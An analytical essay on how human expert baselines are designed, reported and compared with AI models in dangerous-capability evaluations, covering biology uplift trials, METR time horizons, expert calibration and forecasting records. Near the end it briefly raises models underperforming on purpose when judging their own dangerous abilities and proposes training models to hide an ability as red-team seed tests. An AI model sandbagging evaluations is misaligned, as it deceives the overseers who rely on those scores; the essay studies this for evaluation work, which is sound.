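Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They conclude that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the common claim that a model is "super-human". They used measurement theory to develop a framework for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and turned it into the checklist they used for the review.

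The STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for chemical and biological tests, has three criteria for a human baseline and adopts several of these recommendations. Under the standard, organisers should ideally choose the panel's size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They should also watch for recruitment bias, such as when every expert comes from one research group.

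| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the organisers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| The results | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the organisers motivated people, and the time they actually spent on a typical question |

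A developer has to include all of this in its own report, even if somebody else ran the baseline and described it elsewhere. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

These criteria assess how a baseline is reported rather than its quality. An organiser could give five tired biologists three minutes per question, pay them the same whatever they answered, and still receive full marks by disclosing all of it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed. They aim to let readers spot such flaws, which is useful.

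None of the three criteria requires evidence that the experts can do the task. In the paper's example of exemplary reporting, 15 fictional experts qualify through their doctorates, experience and publications. They earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus $200 for a score above 80%, so the top bonus adds only an eighth to the pay of someone who works all eight hours. That may be enough for a conscientious person, but it is a weak incentive to keep working on a hard question.

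### Thirty minutes for experts, ninety for novices

Time limits matter for a striking result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

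The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question on the same benchmarks, though many may have used less because they could stop early if they were making no progress.

The table shows three of the four comparisons. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error for the novices' score, assuming that two novices with models answered each question and that all their answers were independent.

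| Benchmark | Questions given to novices | Novices with models | Experts without models | Margin on the novices' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3% | 31.0% | ±11 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7% | 22.2% | ±8 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3% | 32.5% | ±10 points |

None of the gaps is larger than the margin of error, and the expert scores have margins of error too. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because only ten people took the multiple-choice and written tests. The results are therefore weak evidence that novices with models beat experts, or that experts beat those novices in molecular biology. They are much stronger evidence that models help novices, who scored 10.4% on the pathogen test and 5.1% on the virology test without them.

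The experts might have done better with an extra hour, but they were not given one. The novices without models hardly improved as time passed, which suggests that an extra hour with a search engine helps little if someone doesn't know the subject. An expert might gain more from it because she would know which papers to look for.

The trial did collect data for a fairer comparison. Each novice had to submit a best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the experts' scores with the novices' guesses after half an hour. Novices with models improved over time on the pathogen test, so their lead over the experts would be smaller at that point and might disappear.

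Keeping AI from the experts was more reasonable. If the worry is that a model could replace the specialist a novice used to need, the right comparison is with a specialist working in the usual way. But the trial had no group of experts with models, so it can't show that specialists no longer add anything.

Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds to classify them as novices. The ten novices had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, which fits the label. But some participants in the trial had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical novice would.

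On a longer virology task, people and models took different versions of the test. The organisers gave the human participants the key scientific paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. For one part, the organisers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, which affected three of that part's ten marking criteria. They disclosed the error and graded people on the other seven. Without the disclosure, the human and model scores would have looked comparable.

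### What the 31% means

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also uses the expert score of 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, comparing it with the scores of Reflection's own model and 12 others. The test covers practical laboratory work with dangerous viruses and other pathogens. Every model scored above the expert figure, from 48.3% to 61%.

But SecureBio, which supplied the 31% figure, says only that it is higher than the expert biologists' median score. Those experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields, while the models answered all 100 questions.

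Matching questions to fields probably raised the experts' scores, since an influenza specialist didn't have to answer questions about poxviruses. If the claim is that a model knows more across the whole test than any one biologist, comparing it with the 31% favors the biologists. The matching is a bigger problem if some fields have harder questions than others. An expert who scored 25% on a hard set may be better than one who scored 40% on an easy set, which makes the median of such scores difficult to compare with other scores.

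One solution is to score the model on each expert's own questions and count how many experts it beats. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result on the virology test, in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists within their specialities. That figure still depends on how much time the virologists had and how hard they tried, but it does compare them with the model on topics they know.

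The scoring also makes experts look less knowledgeable than they are. Each question lists several statements, from four to ten on tests of this type, and a candidate must select every correct one and no others. There is no partial credit. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and a question has k statements, then:

chance of a correct answer = pᵏ

If all six statements in a question must be judged correctly and mistakes are independent, an expert who scores 31% judges about 82% of the statements correctly. The best score in Reflection's comparison, 61%, corresponds to about 92%. Experts who score 31% may therefore be competent people who make some mistakes, even though the score makes them sound mostly lost.

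This also makes the result more sensitive to the conditions of the test. The weakest model's 48.3% corresponds to about 89% of statements judged correctly. The experts would have matched it if more time or better pay had helped them judge six or seven more statements in every hundred correctly. Matching the best model would have taken about ten more.

Reflection's other human references are different kinds of statistics. The molecular biology reference of 33% is above the experts' median, while the 14% reference on the World-Class Biology test is above the experts' mean. The virology reference of 21.1% is the experts' accuracy on the 107 questions that don't need an image. Choosing the mean or the median can make a large difference, as it did for the twelve biologists who designed DNA fragments.

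Reflection discloses the matched questions, and Zhang and colleagues disclose the experts' time limit. Readers need both facts to understand the 31%, which is a good argument for the rule that everything should be in one document. Reusing a baseline saves money and scarce experts' time, but any fault in it affects every report that uses it.

### Eight experts

Small panels add another kind of uncertainty. Suppose eight invented experts take a test and score 10%, 14%, 23%, 29%, 34%, 39%, 46% and 53%. Their average is 31% and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of their scores, is 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is:

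31 ± 2.36 × 15 ÷ √8 = 31 ± 12.5

The interval runs from about 18% to 44%. (The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because eight scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.) A model that scores 40% has beaten this panel's average and six of its eight members, but the average of all such experts could quite possibly be above 40%. To narrow the interval to five points either way, the organiser would need about 37 experts, which is more than some fields have.

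This interval describes the average, not the range of individual ability. If a ninth, similar expert took the test, the 95% range for her score would run from zero to nearly 70%. A model that clearly beats the average expert may therefore still fall well short of the best one, which is the relevant comparison for a threshold that refers to world-leading specialists.

The interval also assumes that each score reflects what the person could do. If the two lowest scorers gave up early and could have reached 35%, the average should have been 37%. If the top scorer used a chatbot and would have scored 30% without it, the average should have been 28%. If both happened, the errors only partly cancel, and the correct average is 34%. The organiser would probably notice neither problem, and a larger panel recruited and paid in the same way would have the same problems.

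One person's score can also decide a comparison between small groups. In Reflection's own uplift trial, 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The ten who used Beam averaged 0.4 points. The ten who used Kimi K3, a rival model, averaged 6.6, but one of them scored 56 and the other nine averaged about 1. Reflection treats the difference as slight evidence that Beam is safer, but sensibly concludes only that neither model gave novices material help.

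### Paying people to keep trying

The evaluator METR has published unusually detailed information about the behavior of the people who set its human baselines. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed people on programming, machine-learning and security tasks, then used the times to estimate each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

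Most of the baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. METR also tests applicants, and its job advert *Contractor Software Engineers* offers to pay them for an assessment task that takes between 15 minutes and eight hours. Such a task is much closer to the work than a résumé check, and the pay gives busy professionals one less reason to refuse.

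The advert offers $100 an hour plus bonuses that depend on how long baseliners take on average. For a task that averages four hours, the bonus is $200 for success and $400 for the fastest success. If nobody succeeds, the baseliners split the larger bonus.

About 460 attempts on one set of tasks produced only 286 successes that METR could use. On many of the longer tasks, people failed more than half the time. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom. Kwa and colleagues partly blame their own pay scheme, which gave people a reason to guess quickly or abandon a task for a more promising one.

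The advert's rates show how this could happen. Suppose a baseliner thinks she has a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour task. Her expected success bonus is 0.2 × $200 = $40, or $10 an hour. An easy one-hour task that she has a 90% chance of finishing offers 0.9 × $50 = $45 an hour. So it makes sense for her to drop the hard task, and the organiser then records a failure that is weak evidence about her ability.

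Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for models. It came to about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a longer horizon of about 110 minutes. METR considers the human figure artificially low and doesn't use it to conclude that o3 was ahead of the professionals.

METR instead discards the failed attempts and averages the times of the successful ones, but this can understate what models do. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, while two others quit who would have needed 10 and 12. The average of the successes is 3 hours, but the average for all five would have been about 5. (Both are geometric means, which METR uses because a few very long times would otherwise dominate.) A model that completes the task then gets credit for three hours of human work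 when five would be fairer.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with human success rates despite their imperfections. It objects that METR requires the same reliability from a model on tasks of every length, even though people also fail more often on long ones. This is a fair point about what "human level" should mean. But the paper counts every failure as a limit on human ability, even when someone left for a better-paid task. METR's method ignores all failures, including those of people who couldn't do the work. The recordings METR makes of each attempt could help separate the two groups.

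The problem will get worse as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so measuring newer models requires longer tasks. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost $16,700 before bonuses, and the attempt may well fail.

Some tasks have no successful baseline, and METR used estimates for 21 of them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task of this kind, for which the contributor had to recruit a tester. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor insists that both were honest, and nothing suggests otherwise, but this is still a poor way to collect a number that nobody else will check.

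### Contractors and people who know the code

A competent person can also be slow because the work is unfamiliar. METR gave contractors several real problems from one of its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

| Problem | Who worked on it | Time | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing file that stopped a program | Maintainer | 5 minutes | 1 |
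| A missing file that stopped a program | Contractor | 81 minutes | 1 |
| A fault in a statistical calculation | Maintainer | 20 minutes | 1 |
| A fault in a statistical calculation | Contractor | 113 minutes | 0.25 |

The contractors may have taken longer without being worse programmers, because a maintainer has probably seen a similar fault before and knows which file to open. The models' success rates fitted what METR would expect from the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. With so few problems, the exact ratios don't mean much, but the gap is large enough that the same success by a model could count as more than an hour of human work or as five minutes.

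Biology panels may have the same problem. A virologist who grows a particular virus every week resembles the maintainer, and one with the same degree who works on something else resembles the contractor. The second virologist may even be the better comparison for a threat assessment, because a malicious group probably couldn't recruit the person who knows that virus best. But a developer who claims that a model matches the best specialists needs to compare it with virologists like the first.

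The test format can also take up time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A virologist given 15 minutes for a question in an unfamiliar format may have much less than that for the virology. A few practice questions would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

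### Catching people who use AI

Experts who use a model when the rules forbid it raise the human baseline, which makes models look less impressive. Suppose seven members of a ten-person panel score 31%, and the other three secretly use a model and score 60%. The baseline rises to about 40%. If all ten cheated, the developer would be comparing its model with other models and might report that it was "no better than experts".

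METR discarded some attempts for problems that included using forbidden AI tools, so at least some of its paid professionals apparently broke the rules even though they knew METR was recording them. The paper gives no count. METR allowed AI tools on one set of eight-hour research tasks, and it warns that the human scores there may be too high.

Organisers have several ways to check, and each has an obvious gap.

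| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the screen and sound | A chatbot on the same computer, or long breaks | A phone or a second computer |
| Logging use of the organiser's own AI platform | People who use that platform when they shouldn't | Every other chatbot |
| Comparing answers with models' answers | Copied text or code | Reworded text, and most multiple-choice answers |
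| Hidden questions with known answers | Guessing and carelessness | People who get the right answers from a chatbot |
| Repeating some questions later | Random answers | Consistent mistakes, and people who remember the question |
| Paying for accuracy | Nothing directly, though it gives people a reason to try | Cheating, which it also rewards |

The ABC-Bench baseline used screenshots and comparisons with models' answers to check whether the biologists had used chatbots. Using both checks is better than using either alone, but someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and rewrote it would still pass both.

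Hidden questions would be more useful if organisers included some to which popular models give the same wrong answer. Suppose an honest expert would pick that answer 15% of the time. The chance that she picks it on at least five of six such questions is about 1 in 2,500. Organisers would first have to test the questions on supervised experts, because people may make the same mistakes as the models.

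How participants are paid affects how much checking an organiser needs. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of their own platform but admit that they can't rule out use of other models. They argue that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked in person for an hourly wage with no reward for good answers. That is plausible, but those people also had little reason to try hard. METR's bonuses reward effort but make cheating more tempting, which is probably why it needs the recordings. Paying for accuracy without being able to watch people is arguably the worst combination.

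Even honest people may come across the answers. A few novices in the trial found questions from two public benchmarks posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark. For the other, they asked participants not to look at the answers, since few of its questions could be found. Private questions avoid this problem as long as nobody leaks them.

None of the checks in the table would reveal a false degree or a colleague who sits the test in the expert's place. An organiser can catch the first by calling the university and the second by watching the person work on a video call. A baseline can be useful even if a participant's degree is false, because someone who lied about a doctorate but answers well without help still shows what a skilled person can do. An expert with a real doctorate who stops trying after five minutes lowers the baseline, and checking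 the degree would not detect this.

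## Whether a test score carries over to the judgments that matter

Suppose a virologist has done well on 20 seed questions. She had enough time, didn't use a chatbot, and was graded against a sound answer key. An evaluator then asks her whether a model's plan for making a dangerous pathogen would work, and nobody will ever find out if she was right. Her score is useful only if people who do well on questions with known answers also do well on questions whose answers aren't known.

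Researchers can check only indirectly whether a test score carries over to the questions that matter, because the answers to those questions aren't known. They can check whether good results on some seed questions predict good results on others, and whether people who forecast near-term events accurately view distant risks differently from people who don't.

### From some seed questions to others

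Most of the evidence on seed questions comes from Cooke's method. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 516 experts estimated quantities from their own fields. The subjects included volcanoes, airport safety and the doses at which bioterror agents harm people. Only 133 of the experts passed the usual 5% test of calibration, which Cooke and colleagues call statistical accuracy. But most panels had one or two members who passed, so an organiser who could identify them would gain a lot.

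To test whether seed questions identify the better experts, Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using about 80% of the seed questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split; with ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. The weighted panel had a better combined score (calibration times information) than a panel that counted every expert equally in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to performance weighting would be about 1 in 5.5 million.

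On the held-back questions, however, the equally weighted panels had the higher mean statistical accuracy, at 0.54 against 0.43 for the performance-weighted ones. Both figures are close to the average of about 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would get. Performance weighting had the better overall score because its ranges were narrower. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 of these studies and found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as long. A safety team worried about a rare disaster might reasonably prefer the wider, slightly better calibrated ranges.

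The weights can also change drastically with the choice of questions. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them had all the weight in some versions and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general and not any particular set of weights. This is a problem for an evaluator, who has one panel and one decision to make.

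Seed questions may also improve simple best guesses less than the headline figures suggest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining experts' answers into a single number. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced a typical error 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted panel and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted panel that used the experts' whole ranges. The equally weighted panel, which needs no seed questions, therefore had an error only about 13% higher than the performance-weighted one (1.65 ÷ 1.46).

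Most of the gain therefore came from asking people how unsure they were. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Both ways of combining their full ranges gave estimates close to 200. An evaluator who can't use seed questions can still ask experts for ranges.

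### Skill or luck

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts with good scores were simply lucky. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the experts at random, so that "scrambled expert 1" might have a geologist's answer to the first question and her colleague's answer to the second. If luck on individual questions explains the differences between experts, the scrambled panels should look much like the real one. If some experts are consistently good, shuffling will mix their answers with everyone else's, so scores should differ more in the real panel than in the scrambled ones.

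Cooke and colleagues scrambled each panel 1,000 times and compared its real average statistical accuracy with the 1,000 scrambled averages. By luck alone, the real average would be expected to exceed the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages in 5% of the 49 panels, or 2.45. It did so in 20, and the odds against that happening by chance are more than ten trillion to one. They still estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

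The test gives convincing evidence against luck that varies from question to question, but it can't rule out a bad day. An expert who slept badly may answer every question poorly, and shuffling would break up her run of poor answers just as it would one caused by incompetence. Cooke and colleagues list good and bad days among the kinds of luck they have rejected, but the test doesn't support that claim. To distinguish a bad day from incompetence, an organiser would have to test the same people again some weeks later.

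Forecasting researchers have followed people for longer. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed two seasons of a forecasting tournament on world politics and described growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. This makes it more plausible that the skill lasts, at least when later questions resemble earlier ones.

### The critics of performance weighting

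Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask whether Cooke's method works on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting won in 9 of his 14 studies, and at least 9 wins would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng repeated his test and found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies, but none with 40.

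Cooke (2013) replies in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose two experts forecast ten coin tosses, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads an 80% chance on every toss and the other gave it 20%. They did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the panel's probability for heads is 50%.

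Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the panel's probability for heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That leaves only a 32% chance for tails, the result the panel has to predict. Removing one of the heads has the opposite effect, so the panel gives the correct result a 32% chance each time. Over ten tosses, the probability that the panel assigns to the results falls to (0.32 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of what it was.

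Cooke is right about the bias. It must affect his own tests a little too, because holding back two questions out of ten favours whoever got those two wrong. The 42 wins may therefore understate the advantage. But his example involves two equally bad experts, and removing a single toss would hardly matter if one were much better than the other. Cooke also shows that removing single questions from a real panel's 23 moved the leading expert's weight between 0.41 and 1. This supports his complaint about Clemen's test, but it is also a good reason not to trust the weights too much.

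Winkler and colleagues (2018) and Wilson (2017) doubted that differences in experts' scores reflect anything lasting, although Wilson's work on older studies also found that equal weighting did worse. Cooke answers both with the scrambling test. The test doesn't address another worry that Cooke and colleagues raise, that the results might not extend to the real questions if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences. Cooke's studies almost always compare seeds with other seeds, because the answers to the real questions seldom become known.

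Cooke and his collaborators produced most of the favourable results, so they are largely testing their own method. They have published the data, which lets others repeat the work, but Colson and Cooke report that some outsiders' figures don't match those in the original studies. There is strong evidence that experts differ in skill, but weaker evidence for letting one or two of them decide the result. An evaluator with few seed questions would probably do better to drop the experts who clearly fail them and weight the rest equally.

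### What forecasts about AI have shown

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing whether skill carries over to judgments about AI and catastrophe. In 2022 it asked 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), for predictions about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Participants' accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

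This means that track records can't settle the argument about long-term risks. If the most accurate forecasters had all given low estimates, an outsider would have had some reason to lean that way, but their estimates were much like everyone else's. Forecasting skill may still carry over to long periods, since nobody knows yet who is right. The scores may also have been too crude to show a link, because 38 questions is a short test and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

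The superforecasters' skill at forecasting world politics carried over poorly to AI. On four measures of AI progress, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, while the subject experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Faster progress than expected would affect all four questions at once, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

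Later surveys found similar errors. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that was only five problems out of 15.

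Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that median forecasts were almost exactly right on very hard mathematics and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills that is probably the most relevant to misuse in that survey, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

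Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much language models help with practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came in, how many novices would complete all three tasks.

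| Median forecast | People | Novices with internet only | Novices with models as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Perhaps people who do something every week forget how hard it is for beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so their worse performance could also be partly luck. The trial's result is uncertain too. Its percentages fit 5 of 76 novices succeeding in one group and 4 of 77 in the other, so the true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, which is still far below the 40% the virologists predicted.

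An evaluator should therefore test virologists separately on spotting faults in a protocol and on judging whether a novice could follow it. The evaluator also can't just adjust everyone's estimates upwards, because forecasters tended to underestimate the models' test scores but overestimated how much the models would help novices.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The median answer was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts). That difference is small compared with the spread across the whole group, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Answers moved closer together after participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but they could have been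 copying each other.

Experts' answers about the same risk also seem to depend on how the organiser asks the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, their answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different panel, it again gave 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of event. Some of the panel may not have known about o3. Still, a fivefold difference is worrying if a developer plans to base its safeguards on such a number.

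*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to find out who predicts them well. It describes using those records to weight predictions about the distant future as an open problem. Karger and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

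### How long a test has to be

Even if skill carries over perfectly, a short test may not measure it. Suppose one expert gets 60% of such questions right in the long run and another gets 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser needs about this many questions for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75, this is 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 150. With 20 questions, the 95% margin of error on the weaker expert's score is about 21 points, so she could score anywhere from about 40% to 80%. She would score higher than the stronger expert about one time in nine.

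| Weaker expert | Stronger expert | Questions needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 25 |
| 60% | 75% | 150 |
| 65% | 75% | 330 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |

At 15 minutes a question and $46 an hour, 150 questions would take 37.5 hours and cost about $1,700 per expert. That is affordable for a small panel, but few busy virologists would agree to it. Giving both experts the same questions would reduce the number needed if they tend to find the same ones hard. Asking for probabilities also gives more information per answer than marking it right or wrong.

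A test of 20 or 25 questions can still identify people who are close to guessing, which may be the most valuable thing to know, but it can't rank the rest. Calibration tests have the same limit. Cooke calculates that a badly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, outscores a perfectly calibrated colleague 24% of the time on five seed questions and 14% of the time on ten. With ten questions, the overconfident expert also has a 46% chance of passing the 5% test.

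Forecasters have run into the same problem. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay in Telling the Future by a participant in Tetlock's project, reports that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses, which took him nine months. The essay describes a shorter test, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute, that combines forecasting questions with tasks such as continuing a pattern or updating a probability. The abstract of the paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that one hour of testing explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. The essay gives lower figures, more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone.

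These are impressive results for such a short test, and an evaluator who wants probabilities from its experts could use the test. Like the 25-question test, it is better at identifying the worst performers than the best. It also measures forecasting skill, so it would show little about whether someone can find the step that would make a protocol fail.

### When models outscore the experts

Models now outscore most experts on several virology tests and are catching up in forecasting. Organisers may soon have nobody who can outperform the model to write or mark a test. This matters less if the answers don't depend on expert opinion. For example, a biologist can check whether bacteria grew in an experiment without being better at biology than the model.

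| Where the answer comes from | What it can settle | How long it takes | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment | Whether a harmless laboratory plan works, or an attack breaks into a test computer | Minutes for software, days or weeks for biology | Carrying it out properly |
| A machine-checked proof | Whether a mathematical argument is valid, or a program meets an exact specification | Little time, once the proof is in formal language | Making sure the formal statement matches the intended question |
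| Later events | What the next model scores, or what a trial finds | Months or years | Wording the question and deciding the outcome |

Machine-checked proof is the most reliable of the three where it applies. A program such as Lean checks every step, so a mathematician can rely on a proof she could never have found. An organiser could show experts several arguments, ask which are valid, and use the program to mark their answers. This would suit people who assess a model's mathematics or the security of its code. The method can't test judgments about whether a virus will grow, because nobody can derive that from axioms.

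Forecasts by both people and models can be scored against later events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

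A live contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. The organisers did not need to be better forecasters than any of the contestants to run the contest.

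Like people, models have trouble when the questions change. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success declines on other kinds. One example is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The estimates of epidemic risk if models reach a certain skill are also conditional.

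An evaluator also has to decide how to use an expert who scores lower than the model. Suppose a model judges 100 harmless plans, and laboratory tests show that it was right about 90. An expert disagrees with it on 20 plans and is right about 6 of them. If the evaluator lets her overrule the model, the number of correct judgments falls from 90 to 82. But she also caught six of the model's ten mistakes, so excluding her would lose useful information. The evaluator could treat her disagreements as a reason for another check, by experiment where possible. This calculation assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly, which an evaluator can't take for granted when the model is judging its own dangerous abilities.

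Evaluators can even make seed questions for red teamers. They could train a model to hide a harmless ability and see who discovers it. If a red teamer finds nothing in five such models, evaluators have reason to doubt her when she finds nothing in a sixth.

Several of the judgments behind a release decision can't be checked with any of these methods, including whether a complete plan for a pandemic pathogen would work and whether a terrorist group would have the patience and discipline to finish it. Evaluators might be able to test whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist on harmless work, but not on the weapons work the threshold covers.

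Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are the hardest to check. A year without a human-caused epidemic is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 90 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by three to one.
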